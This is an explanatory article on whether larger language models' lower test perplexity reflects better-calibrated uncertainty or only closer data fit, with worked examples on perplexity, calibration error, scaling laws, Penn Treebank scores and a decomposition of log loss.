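# Larger language models and lower test perplexity: does scaling improve predictive uncertainty or only data fit?

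## What perplexity measures, and three meanings of predictive uncertainty

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to everything that could come next in a piece of text. Researchers grade these models by perplexity, which falls as a model gives more probability to the words that actually come next in text it hasn't seen. Larger models tend to have lower perplexity. *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models* lists scores on Penn Treebank, a standard test collection of newspaper text, of 82.7 for a network with 20 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 78.4 for a version with 66 million.

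People disagree about what larger language models' lower test perplexity means. It may show that they handle uncertainty better, since a model's probabilities express how uncertain its predictions are, or only that they imitate their data more closely. The answer depends on what perplexity measures and what "better uncertainty" means.

### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for non-specialists, describes the usual method for building the vocabulary of tokens. The method starts with single characters, adds the most frequent neighbouring pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

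A language model takes a context, meaning all the tokens so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1. Real vocabularies have many thousands of tokens, but if the only tokens were "apple", "banana" and "orange", a model might give them probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. To produce text, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. To grade the model, software instead goes through text that was not in the training data and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

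Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average of minus the logarithm of those probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of log loss. For a text of N tokens:

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | tokens before it)

perplexity = exp(log loss)

Take the text "The cat sat down" as four tokens, and suppose a model gives them these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | −ln p (nats) | −log₂ p (bits) |
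|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| cat | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| sat | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 |
| down | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Sum | | 5.55 | 8 |

The average is 1.39 nats (the unit that goes with the natural logarithm), and its exponential, the perplexity, is 4. A model with a perplexity of k has the same average loss as one that guesses evenly among k options at every step, so a perplexity of 4 matches guessing evenly among four. One very low probability for a word that does occur can greatly raise the perplexity of a whole text. If the model had given "sat" a probability of 1/1000, the perplexity would have been 13.4. A probability of zero would have made it infinite, which is why models in practice keep every probability above zero.

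Developers also use log loss to train the model, adjusting its parameters step by step to lower the loss on a large body of text. A model with no further training is a base model; *Language Models* gives GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA as examples. Assistants such as ChatGPT start as base models and then go through post-training. This can include training on instructions with example answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Post-training has aims other than predicting text, so perplexity is mainly a measure of base models.

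### Why perplexity is not one over accuracy

A perplexity of 4 means a model is right one time in four only if it guesses evenly among four options. Suppose one of two options comes up 90 percent of the time, and a forecaster gives it a probability of 0.9. The log loss is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats, so the perplexity is 1.38. One over 1.38 is 72 percent, but always picking the likelier option is right 90 percent of the time. The gap can be much larger in running text. A model from 1992 had a perplexity of 247 per word on the Brown Corpus, a million words of American English. One over 247 is 0.4 percent, but guessing "the" every time, regardless of context, would be right for 7 percent of the words.

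Perplexity depends on the stated probabilities, while accuracy depends only on which option is favoured. Entropy helps show this difference. The entropy of a prediction is the average of −log p when outcomes follow the prediction's own probabilities, which is the log loss to expect if the prediction were true. The three forecasters below all favour the more likely option in the same 90/10 choice, so each has an accuracy of 90 percent.

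| Stated probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Actual log loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.673 | 0.551 | 1.74 |
| 90/10 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1.38 |
| 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.470 | 1.60 |

The hesitant forecaster and the overconfident one both have a higher expected log loss than the forecaster who states the true probabilities, and only this third forecaster's entropy equals its expected loss. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites as a standard result that expected log loss is lowest if and only if the stated probabilities equal the true ones.

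That minimum is usually above zero. Many names could follow "Her name was", and a predictor that knew the exact frequency of each would still guess wrong most of the time. The log loss of a predictor that knows the true distribution is called the irreducible loss. Nobody knows its exact value for English, so we can't tell from a model's log loss alone how far the model is from the best possible result, as The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* points out.

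Perplexity depends on both how often a model is right and how well its confidence matches its accuracy, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the case where a model chooses between two options and always has the same confidence. By this formula, a model with 80 percent accuracy and a confidence of 0.80 has a perplexity of 1.65. A model with 85 percent accuracy and a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.01, so choosing the model with lower perplexity would mean choosing the less accurate one.

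### Nats, bits and bytes

Log loss is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits), but perplexity is the same either way. Perplexity does depend on the tokenizer. Suppose another tokenizer cuts "The cat sat down" into eight pieces, and the model's total loss on the text is still 8 bits. Its average loss is then 1 bit per token, so its perplexity falls from 4 to 2, although it predicts the text no better. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that released models with finer tokenizers tended to have lower raw perplexity, and that correcting for token count changed scores by anywhere from 0 to over 20 percent.

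Researchers therefore often divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters (one byte per plain English letter or space). *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (log loss in nats / ln 2)

"The cat sat down" has 16 bytes, so its total of 8 bits is 0.5 bits per byte under both tokenizers. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language model fit, uses the same measure when models have different vocabularies.

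Bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) tested it on untrained models that gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token. The two effects do not cancel, and on English web text the untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of around 24,000. A clean comparison of small and large models therefore uses the same tokenizer and test text for both.

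### Calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In an example from Guo and colleagues, if a model makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Calibration differs from accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The deeper network made fewer errors, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, whereas the shallower network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

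The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after predictions are sorted into confidence bins. Confidence here means the probability of the model's top guess. Each bin's gap counts in proportion to the number of predictions in it. An invented example with 1,000 next-token predictions:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
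|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 300 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 200 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 300 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

ECE = 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.037

On average, then, confidence differs from accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. This figure depends partly on the choice of bins, a weakness that *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) stresses. If the same 1,000 predictions all go into one bin, the underconfidence in the 0 to 0.25 range offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere. The average confidence is then 0.547 and the accuracy 0.522, so the ECE falls to 0.025.

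ECE also checks only the probability of the model's top guess. Full calibration is stricter. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as P(Y = y | f(X) = p) = p_y, which means that across all contexts where the model gives the same set of probabilities, each possible token must follow at a rate equal to its predicted probability. A language model spreads its probability over thousands of tokens, and many of its predictions have no strong favourite, so a low ECE leaves much of the distribution unchecked.

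### Three things "better predictive uncertainty" can mean

In the simplest sense, better uncertainty means probabilities that match frequencies. A weather forecaster who says "70 percent chance of rain" on a hundred days is calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. *Calibration resolves epistemic uncertainty* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, explains that people who rely only on a calibrated forecast can do no better than to treat its probabilities as true.

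A forecast can match observed frequencies and still be nearly useless. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days in a town. One forecaster announces a 30 percent chance every day, while another studies the charts and announces 90 percent on a quarter of the days and 10 percent on the rest, and on each kind of day it rains as often as announced. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide whether to take an umbrella. So "better" can also mean probabilities that distinguish contexts better and leave less uncertainty about each case. Log loss reflects this difference, with a perplexity of 1.84 for the constant forecast and 1.38 for the one based on charts. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives a similar example for text, a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency. Such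 a model is fully calibrated but can't use the preceding words to finish a sentence.

A better log loss can thus come from more accurate confidence or from sharper predictions, and the total does not show which. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) describes a well-known method for estimating uncertainty in numerical predictions that matched or beat its rivals on log-likelihood (log loss with the sign reversed, so that higher is better) on all ten of its test datasets. The method also had smaller prediction errors on nine of them, so it was unclear whether its uncertainty estimates explained its log-likelihood results.

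The remaining meaning is the ability to tell ignorance from randomness. Someone who does not follow football may give 50 percent to heads in the coin toss before a match and 50 percent to the home side winning. Reading about the teams could change the estimate for the match a lot, but it would not change the one for the coin. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness. In language, aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the text itself, and *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) notes that it would remain even for an infinitely large model with infinite training data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or capacity could remove it. A model may spread its probability over many tokens both after "Her name was" and after "The capital of Burkina Faso is", but only the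 second spread reflects a gap in knowledge.

A single set of probabilities does not show this distinction, since 50 percent looks the same in both cases, and calibration does not show it either. Researchers need an additional method. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* describes one, which is to train a dozen or so models and see how much their predictions differ.

A model can even have a better test log-likelihood when its uncertainty estimates are worse. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, studied networks that keep a range of plausible parameter settings instead of a single one. They fitted a curve to training data with a gap in the middle. Their reference method, which is slow but close to exact, gave wide uncertainty across the gap. A faster approximation gave the same average curve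 with far narrower uncertainty, but it had the better test log-likelihood (−0.25 against −0.42) because the test points happened to lie near the curve. These networks were small and the task was much simpler than language modelling, but *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) reports the same kind of reversal across a range of approximations.

### The two readings of falling perplexity

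On one reading, a fall in perplexity shows only that a model fits the data better. Log loss measures how closely a model's probabilities follow the text people wrote, and a model can improve by learning more grammar and facts without its confidence becoming more trustworthy. The probability of a token is also not the probability that a statement is true. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that generation probabilities should not be used as confidence scores at all, and *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) warns that models learn to imitate the writing of people who are often badly calibrated themselves.

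The opposing view is that fit and uncertainty are not separate for probabilistic predictions. Log loss penalizes both overconfidence and underconfidence, which is why *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) uses log-likelihood to judge both model fit and the quality of uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues add that if a model is calibrated, its loss exceeds the irreducible level only because its predictions miss information in the context. On this account, a larger calibrated model with a lower loss on the same text has less epistemic uncertainty.

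## How perplexity has fallen with model size on Penn Treebank and other text

Perplexity on Penn Treebank has fallen over a long series of models, from tables of word counts to GPT-3, but model size is only one of the causes. In more recent experiments that control better for the other causes, loss still falls in a regular way as model size increases.

### The Penn Treebank test

The Penn Treebank text consists of Wall Street Journal articles. Language modelling researchers use a simplified version that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues prepared in 2010. Mikolov's group put every word in lower case, removed the punctuation and replaced each number with the letter N. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced all others with a placeholder for unknown words. "In 1988, Smith bought 300 shares" would become "in N smith bought N shares" if "smith" were in the vocabulary.

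In *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) counted 929,590 tokens of training text in Penn Treebank, 73,761 of validation text (for choosing a model's settings) and 82,431 of test text. The placeholder makes up 4.8 percent of the tokens. They considered the benchmark unrealistic because ordinary writing has capital letters, punctuation and many rare words, so they released an alternative called WikiText. Its smaller version, WikiText-2, has about two million words from Wikipedia articles and a vocabulary of over 33,000.

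### Scores from word counts to GPT-3

The oldest model in the table below is a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words in the training text. An LSTM is a neural network that reads one word at a time and updates an internal memory. GPT-2 and GPT-3, both from OpenAI, are transformers, which can draw directly on every earlier token in the context. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) compiles the earlier models' scores and adds those of its own model, AWD-LSTM. The GPT-2 scores are from *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), and OpenAI published the GPT-3 score in 2020.

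| Model | Parameters | Trained on Penn Treebank | Test perplexity | Nats per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | about 2 million | yes | 141.2 | 4.95 |
| LSTM (2014) | 20 million | yes | 82.7 | 4.42 |
| AWD-LSTM | 24 million | yes | 57.3 | 4.05 |
| GPT-2, smallest | 117 million | no | 65.85 | 4.19 |
| GPT-2 | 345 million | no | 47.33 | 3.86 |
| GPT-2 | 762 million | no | 40.31 | 3.70 |
| GPT-2, largest | 1.5 billion | no | 35.76 | 3.58 |
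| GPT-3 | 175 billion | no | 20.50 | 3.02 |

Perplexity points make the early progress look larger than it was. Perplexity fell by 84 points from the 5-gram model to AWD-LSTM, but by only 37 from AWD-LSTM to GPT-3. Measured as cross-entropy, the second drop is the larger one, at 1.03 nats per word compared with 0.90. Halving perplexity always lowers cross-entropy by 0.69 nats per word, whether perplexity goes from 140 to 70 or from 40 to 20.

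### Size, method and training data

Much of the early fall in perplexity had little to do with size. The 2014 LSTM had 20 million parameters. NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a leaderboard, lists a 2022 recurrent network with 24 million parameters and a perplexity of 47.9. Better design and training thus lowered log perplexity by 0.55 nats at almost the same size. More than tripling the 2014 network's size, to 66 million parameters, lowered it by only 0.05 nats. The 2022 network reached 42.9 with dynamic evaluation, in which a model keeps training on the test text as it is being tested. Some of the leaderboard's scores use this technique, which makes them hard to compare with the rest.

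With so little training text, a larger model can do worse. AWD-LSTM represents each word by a list of 400 numbers. When Merity and colleagues lengthened these lists to match the size of the network's internal layers, the model grew from 24 to 43 million parameters and its test perplexity rose from 57.3 to 65.6. They attributed the rise to overfitting, meaning the model had learned details of its training text that did not help it predict new text.

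The four GPT-2 models give a cleaner comparison because they share a design and a training set, WebText, of about 8 million web documents. The developers tuned only the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each model. None of the models trained on Penn Treebank's training text. The largest has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its loss on Penn Treebank is 0.61 nats per word lower. Each increase in size lowered the loss, and all four models still underfitted WebText, so they showed no sign of the overfitting that had hurt the larger AWD-LSTM.

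Training on the benchmark also matters a great deal. The smallest GPT-2 has five times as many parameters as AWD-LSTM and was trained on far more text, yet its perplexity is higher because AWD-LSTM was trained on text from the same newspaper in the same unusual format.

GPT-3 has 113 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, and its loss is 0.56 nats lower. It also trained on 300 billion tokens from a broader mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The scores can't separate the effect of the added parameters from that of the extra text.

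### Tokenizers, the placeholder and overlap with training data

AWD-LSTM predicts whole words, whereas GPT-2 predicts tokens, which can be pieces of words. To make the scores comparable, Radford and colleagues added up GPT-2's loss over all the tokens and divided by the number of words in the benchmark. Many later papers divide by the model's own token count instead, which gives lower figures. At 1.2 tokens per word, a perplexity of 11.7 per token equals 19.1 per word.

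A similar calculation can put models with different tokenizers on one scale. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy raise a model's perplexity to the power of its token count divided by a reference model's token count. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B splits the WikiText-2 test set into 328,704 tokens, while the reference model, Llama 3, splits it into 288,768. The correction raises Mixtral's perplexity from 4.10 to 4.99.

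The unusual format of Penn Treebank is harder to correct for. Its placeholder makes up 4.8 percent of the benchmark's tokens but occurs only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of WebText. Unlike a model trained on the benchmark, one trained on ordinary text does not learn to expect it. Each extra nat of loss on the placeholder adds 0.048 nats to the average loss, which raises perplexity by about 5 percent. If a model's loss on each placeholder were 7 nats higher than another model's, its perplexity would be 40 percent higher even if the two predicted every real word equally well.

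Radford and colleagues reduced such problems with software that undoes part of the benchmark's formatting before the model reads the text. This lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points across the benchmarks they tried. On Penn Treebank, a drop of that size would lower the largest model's loss by 0.07 to 0.13 nats, about as much as the 0.12 nats gained by doubling the parameters from 762 million to 1.5 billion.

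Perplexity can also fall because a model predicts the placeholder better, rather than actual words. Merity and colleagues added a cache to AWD-LSTM, which raises the probability of words that appeared recently. On WikiText-2, which also has a placeholder, the cache reduced the total loss on the placeholder about five times as much as on any other word.

A model may also have seen the test text during training, a problem known as contamination. Radford and colleagues searched WebText for eight-word sequences from each test set. WebText contained 0.88 percent of the Penn Treebank sequences, while the benchmark's own training text contained 2.67 percent. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, removing every example with any overlap changed the largest model's perplexity only from 8.6 to 8.7. Overlap this small can't explain the fall in Penn Treebank perplexity from 65.85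 to 35.76.

It is less clear whether GPT-3's training data included the Penn Treebank test text. OpenAI left out several other benchmarks because the training data contained all or much of their text, but it kept Penn Treebank, reasoning that the articles are older than the modern internet. However, people can put old articles online later, and a fault in OpenAI's filter let some benchmark test material into the training data. Larger models can memorize more, so they may gain more from any test text in the training data, and that gain will look like an effect of scale.

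### Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 in recent work

In 2026, researchers still use Penn Treebank, often as one of several checks on a technical change to a model. *SEPTQ* (2026) tests a way of storing parameters with fewer bits, and uses the benchmark to measure how much this harms models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Researchers also use Penn Treebank to test diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in or revising many positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Dynamic Chunking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares four small models on seven collections of text, and a conventional left-to-right model scored best on Penn Treebank.

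Larger models still have lower perplexity in some of this work. In *Beyond Masks* (2026), one kind of diffusion model had a perplexity of 108.79 in its small version and 81.05 in its medium version, a fall of 0.29 nats. These figures are not directly comparable with the older ones, because diffusion researchers may use a different part of the benchmark. For example, *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond* (2026) scores models on the validation text instead of the test text.

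Among compressed versions of newer models, perplexity does not fall steadily with size. *Sequential Functional Structured Tucker Compression for Large Language Model Attentions* (2026) reports a Penn Treebank perplexity of 12.94 for a compressed Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-32B, four times the size, scored 13.49 with the same method. Across seven compression methods, the larger model did better with four and worse with three. Compression may harm the two models to different degrees, so these results are weak evidence about the original models.

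The format of the text can also affect perplexity more than model size does. In the same experiments, a compressed Llama-2-13B scored 52.27 on Penn Treebank but 4.98 on WikiText-2, while the smaller and newer Llama-3-8B scored 11.70 and 6.36. The paper attributes similarly high scores for a Mistral model to a mismatch with the benchmark's text and the tokenizer, which may also explain Llama-2-13B's high score on Penn Treebank.

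WikiText-2 gives a clearer view of current families. Taylor and McCoy measured these perplexities per token:

| Family | Perplexity by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 10.20 (1 billion), 8.08 (3 billion), 6.40 (8 billion), 2.82 (70 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | 10.80 (1 billion), 7.44 (4 billion), 5.78 (12 billion), 4.74 (27 billion) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 13.91 (0.5 billion), 9.80 (1.5 billion), 8.42 (3 billion) |

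Within each model family in the table, larger models have lower perplexity. Taylor and McCoy fitted a line to 13 models that use all their parameters for every token, after correcting for token counts. In this fit, perplexity falls by about half with each tenfold increase in parameters. The exception in their data was Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion of its roughly 109 billion parameters for each token and had a higher perplexity than the Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

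In the Llama family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowers the loss on WikiText-2 by 0.82 nats per token, while a similar increase from 1 to 8 billion lowers it by only 0.46. The larger drop looks suspicious because gains from scale usually shrink as models grow. The largest model may have memorized some of the test set, since WikiText-2 consists of Wikipedia articles and language models commonly train on Wikipedia. Differences in how Meta trained the models could also contribute.

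### The scaling law for loss

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known form is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the log loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the losses of many trained models.

E estimates the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size. The exponent a sets how fast this loss shrinks as N grows, and A sets its scale. B/D^b is the corresponding loss from limited training data. Adding parameters lowers only A/N^a, so a model trained on too little text will hardly benefit from them.

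Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted an earlier version with no E. When data was plentiful, they found the loss to be proportional to N^−0.076, so ten times as many parameters cut the total loss by 16 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the full formula to more than 400 models and obtained:

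L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 (in nats per token)

The exponents 0.076 and 0.34 are not directly comparable because Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 describes the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove, while 0.34 describes only the loss from limited model size.

The formula shows why a smaller model can have a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with fewer parameters than GPT-3 and more data:

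| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The formula's figures for GPT-3 are only illustrative, because GPT-3 had a different tokenizer and training set. By the formula, doubling GPT-3's parameters would lower its loss by 0.01 nats per token, and doubling its data would lower it by 0.04. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20, because OpenAI had followed Kaplan and colleagues' analysis, which favoured large models and relatively little text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so if the formula's two exponents are equal, increasing parameters and data in the same proportion reaches a given loss with the least compute.

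### Current fits on new text

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the losses of 77 openly released models on web text collected in August 2026. To make overlap with the training data less likely, they selected pages that mentioned a date between June and August. They measured loss per byte and fitted a formula with only a size term:

L = E + A × (N / 1 billion)^−η

A is now the reducible loss of a model with one billion parameters, and η is the size exponent. E is fixed at 0.317 nats per byte for every family.

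| Family | Range of sizes | Size exponent η | Fall in reducible loss per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 0.191 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.222 | 40% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 190 million to 1.3 billion | 0.246 | 43% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 0.247 | 43% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 0.253 | 44% |
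| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.313 | 51% |

The improvement with size also appears on C4 and Dolma, two large collections of training text, so it is not limited to Penn Treebank or to old text that the models may have memorized. Across Delphi's eleven model sizes, average loss fell with each increase in size.

The exponents mix the effects of model size and data to different degrees. Every Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens, so the family's exponent reflects size alone. But the fit subtracts only E, so the constant data term remains in the reducible loss and makes the exponent look smaller. In the Delphi family, the training text grew with the models, from 1.2 billion to 160 billion tokens, so the data term shrank along with the size term and made the curve steeper. DataDecide also gave its larger models more data. Reading 0.313 as the effect of parameters alone would overestimate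 that effect.

The percentage fall in reducible loss (the loss minus E) also depends on the value of E. Between the Delphi models with 1 billion and 9.7 billion parameters, the loss fell from 0.583 to 0.446 nats per byte, or by 23 percent. With E at 0.317, the reducible loss fell from 0.266 to 0.129, or by 51 percent. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues considered values of E from 0.260 to 0.334, which give falls of 42 to 55 percent. The measured fall of 0.137 nats per byte does not depend on E, so it is more certain than the percentage fall in reducible loss.

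### What a single total leaves open

OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3 found that larger models had lower loss and also did better on a wide range of tasks, including answering factual questions. This is good evidence that at least part of the lower loss reflects useful knowledge, rather than only accidental details of the training text, a possibility the paper had raised. However, a model with more knowledge can still be overconfident.

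The loss curve can't show how much of an improvement comes from better calibration, because each point on it combines calibration error and missing information. Suppose a small model has a reducible loss of 1.0 nat per token, with 0.1 from calibration error and 0.9 from missing information, and a larger model has a reducible loss of 0.5. The larger model would have the same perplexity whether it had no calibration error and 0.5 nats of missing information, or 0.2 nats of calibration error and 0.3 of missing information. In the second case, its stated probabilities would be less reliable than the small model's, despite its lower loss.

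## Splitting log loss into calibration error and missing information

Weather researchers long ago faced the problem that a single score mixes two kinds of error. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) gives a solution for every scoring rule on which only the true probabilities earn the best expected score. These rules include log loss and the Brier score, which uses squared errors. The solution splits a language model's log loss exactly into irreducible loss, calibration error and missing information.

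### Grouping contexts by prediction

Let X be the context, Y the next token, and q the model's prediction, which is the full list of probabilities it gives for the next token after X. The derivation groups all contexts in which the model makes the same prediction q, and c(q) is the distribution of the tokens that actually follow in that group. For example, if the model makes the same prediction q in 1,000 contexts, giving "yes" a probability of 0.7, and "yes" comes next in 600 of them, then c(q) gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. A fully calibrated model has c(q) = q for every prediction it makes.

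The derivation also needs the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra log loss from stating q when tokens follow the distribution c:

KL(c‖q) = Σ c(y) × ln(c(y) / q(y))

It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

Start with a single group. Its tokens follow c, so the average loss in the group is −Σ c(y) ln q(y). Since ln q equals ln c minus ln(c/q), this loss has two parts, the entropy of c and a divergence:

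−Σ c(y) ln q(y) = H(c) + KL(c‖q)

Averaging over all groups gives:

log loss = H(Y|q) + mean KL(c(q)‖q)

H(Y|q) is the uncertainty about the next token that remains for someone who sees the model's prediction but not the context. The model computes its prediction from the context, so someone who reads the context knows at least as much. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for a reader who also knows the true distribution after every context, and it is the irreducible loss. The difference between the two is a quantity called conditional mutual information, I(Y;X|q):

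H(Y|q) = H(Y|X) + I(Y;X|q)

Substituting this into the previous line completes the split:

log loss = H(Y|X) + mean KL(c(q)‖q) + I(Y;X|q)

log loss = irreducible loss + calibration error + missing information

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove the formula in this form. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) also divides the loss exactly, using the rank of the correct token, but this formula is the one that isolates calibration.

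None of the three parts can be negative. Calibration error is zero only if the model is fully calibrated. Missing information is zero only if all contexts that receive the same prediction also have the same true distribution.

The irreducible loss depends on what counts as the context. Suppose a character's name appears on page 1 of a story, and a model can read only the last two pages. Uncertainty about the name is irreducible given those two pages, but it counts as missing information if the context is the whole story. A fair comparison of two models therefore gives both the same context. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado add a fourth term for facts that would help prediction but lie outside the input.

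### Calibrated models that know very little

A model that always assigns each word a probability equal to its overall frequency has zero calibration error. Its prediction never changes, so all contexts belong to one group, and in that group each word comes next exactly as often as predicted. The missing information is all the information that the context provides about the next word.

Bröcker proves a more general result, that true frequencies are calibrated whatever information they are based on. For example, a model might look only at the previous word and state the true frequency of each word that can follow it. If several previous words lead to the same prediction q, the next word has distribution q after each of them, so it also has distribution q across the group. The same argument applies to a model that looks at the previous four words or the previous thousand.

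When such models use more of the context, their missing information falls or stays the same, and their calibration error remains zero. Perplexity can therefore fall from that of a model using only word frequencies to the lowest possible value without any change in calibration. Real models that count word sequences, such as the 5-gram model on Penn Treebank, have to estimate the frequencies from limited text, so they can be miscalibrated.

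For a fully calibrated model, log loss equals the average entropy of its predictions. Among contexts that receive the same prediction q, the tokens follow q, so the average loss is −Σ q(y) ln q(y), which is the entropy of q. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that this average entropy is the sum of aleatoric uncertainty (the irreducible loss) and epistemic uncertainty (the missing information).

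A model's log loss can equal its entropy even when the model is badly calibrated. For example, a model that gives two options a probability of 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and its loss is also 0.693 nats whichever option comes up. The two are therefore equal even if one option comes up 90 percent of the time.

### An example with two contexts

Suppose text contains only two contexts, A and B, which are equally common. The next word is always "yes" or "no". After A it is "yes" 90 percent of the time, and after B 10 percent of the time. Four models predict it:

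| Model | Probability of "yes" after A and B | Log loss (nats) | Perplexity | Calibration error | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Exact | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 1.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.470 | 1.60 | 0.144 | 0 |
| Extreme | 0.9999 and 0.0001 | 0.921 | 2.51 | 0.596 | 0 |

The irreducible loss is 0.325 nats for all four, and the three parts add up to the log loss apart from rounding. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use the constant model as an example of a forecast that is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell cases apart. The model gives both A and B a 50% chance of "yes", and "yes" follows half the time across the two. Its missing information is the divergence between the true 90/10 and the stated 50/50, which is 0.368 nats.

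The overconfident model puts A and B in separate groups, so it misses no information. Its calibration error after A is:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144

The error after B is the same by symmetry.

Replacing the constant model with the exact one lowers perplexity from 2.00 to 1.38, and calibration error stays at zero. Replacing the constant model with the overconfident one raises calibration error from 0 to 0.144, but perplexity still falls from 2.00 to 1.60 because missing information falls by a larger amount, 0.368. Replacing the extreme model with the constant one, which makes the same prediction for A and B, lowers perplexity from 2.51 to 2.00 even though missing information rises from 0 to 0.368.

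When perplexity falls on the same text, at least one of calibration error and missing information has fallen, but the other may have risen. Bröcker reaches the same conclusion for forecasts in general. Even if one forecaster's predictions are enough to reproduce another's, the score may favour either of them unless both are calibrated.

Lower perplexity can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose that "yes" stands for an accident costing $100, and that insurance costs $5. Someone who trusts the constant model expects to lose $50 without insurance, so they always buy it. Someone who trusts the overconfident model buys it after A, but after B they expect to lose only $1, so they go without and lose $10 on average. Their average cost is $7.50, compared with $5 for the constant model's user, although their model has the lower perplexity. If the insurance costs $40, the overconfident model's user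 does better. They pay $40 after A and lose $10 on average after B, an average of $25, while the constant model's user always pays $40.

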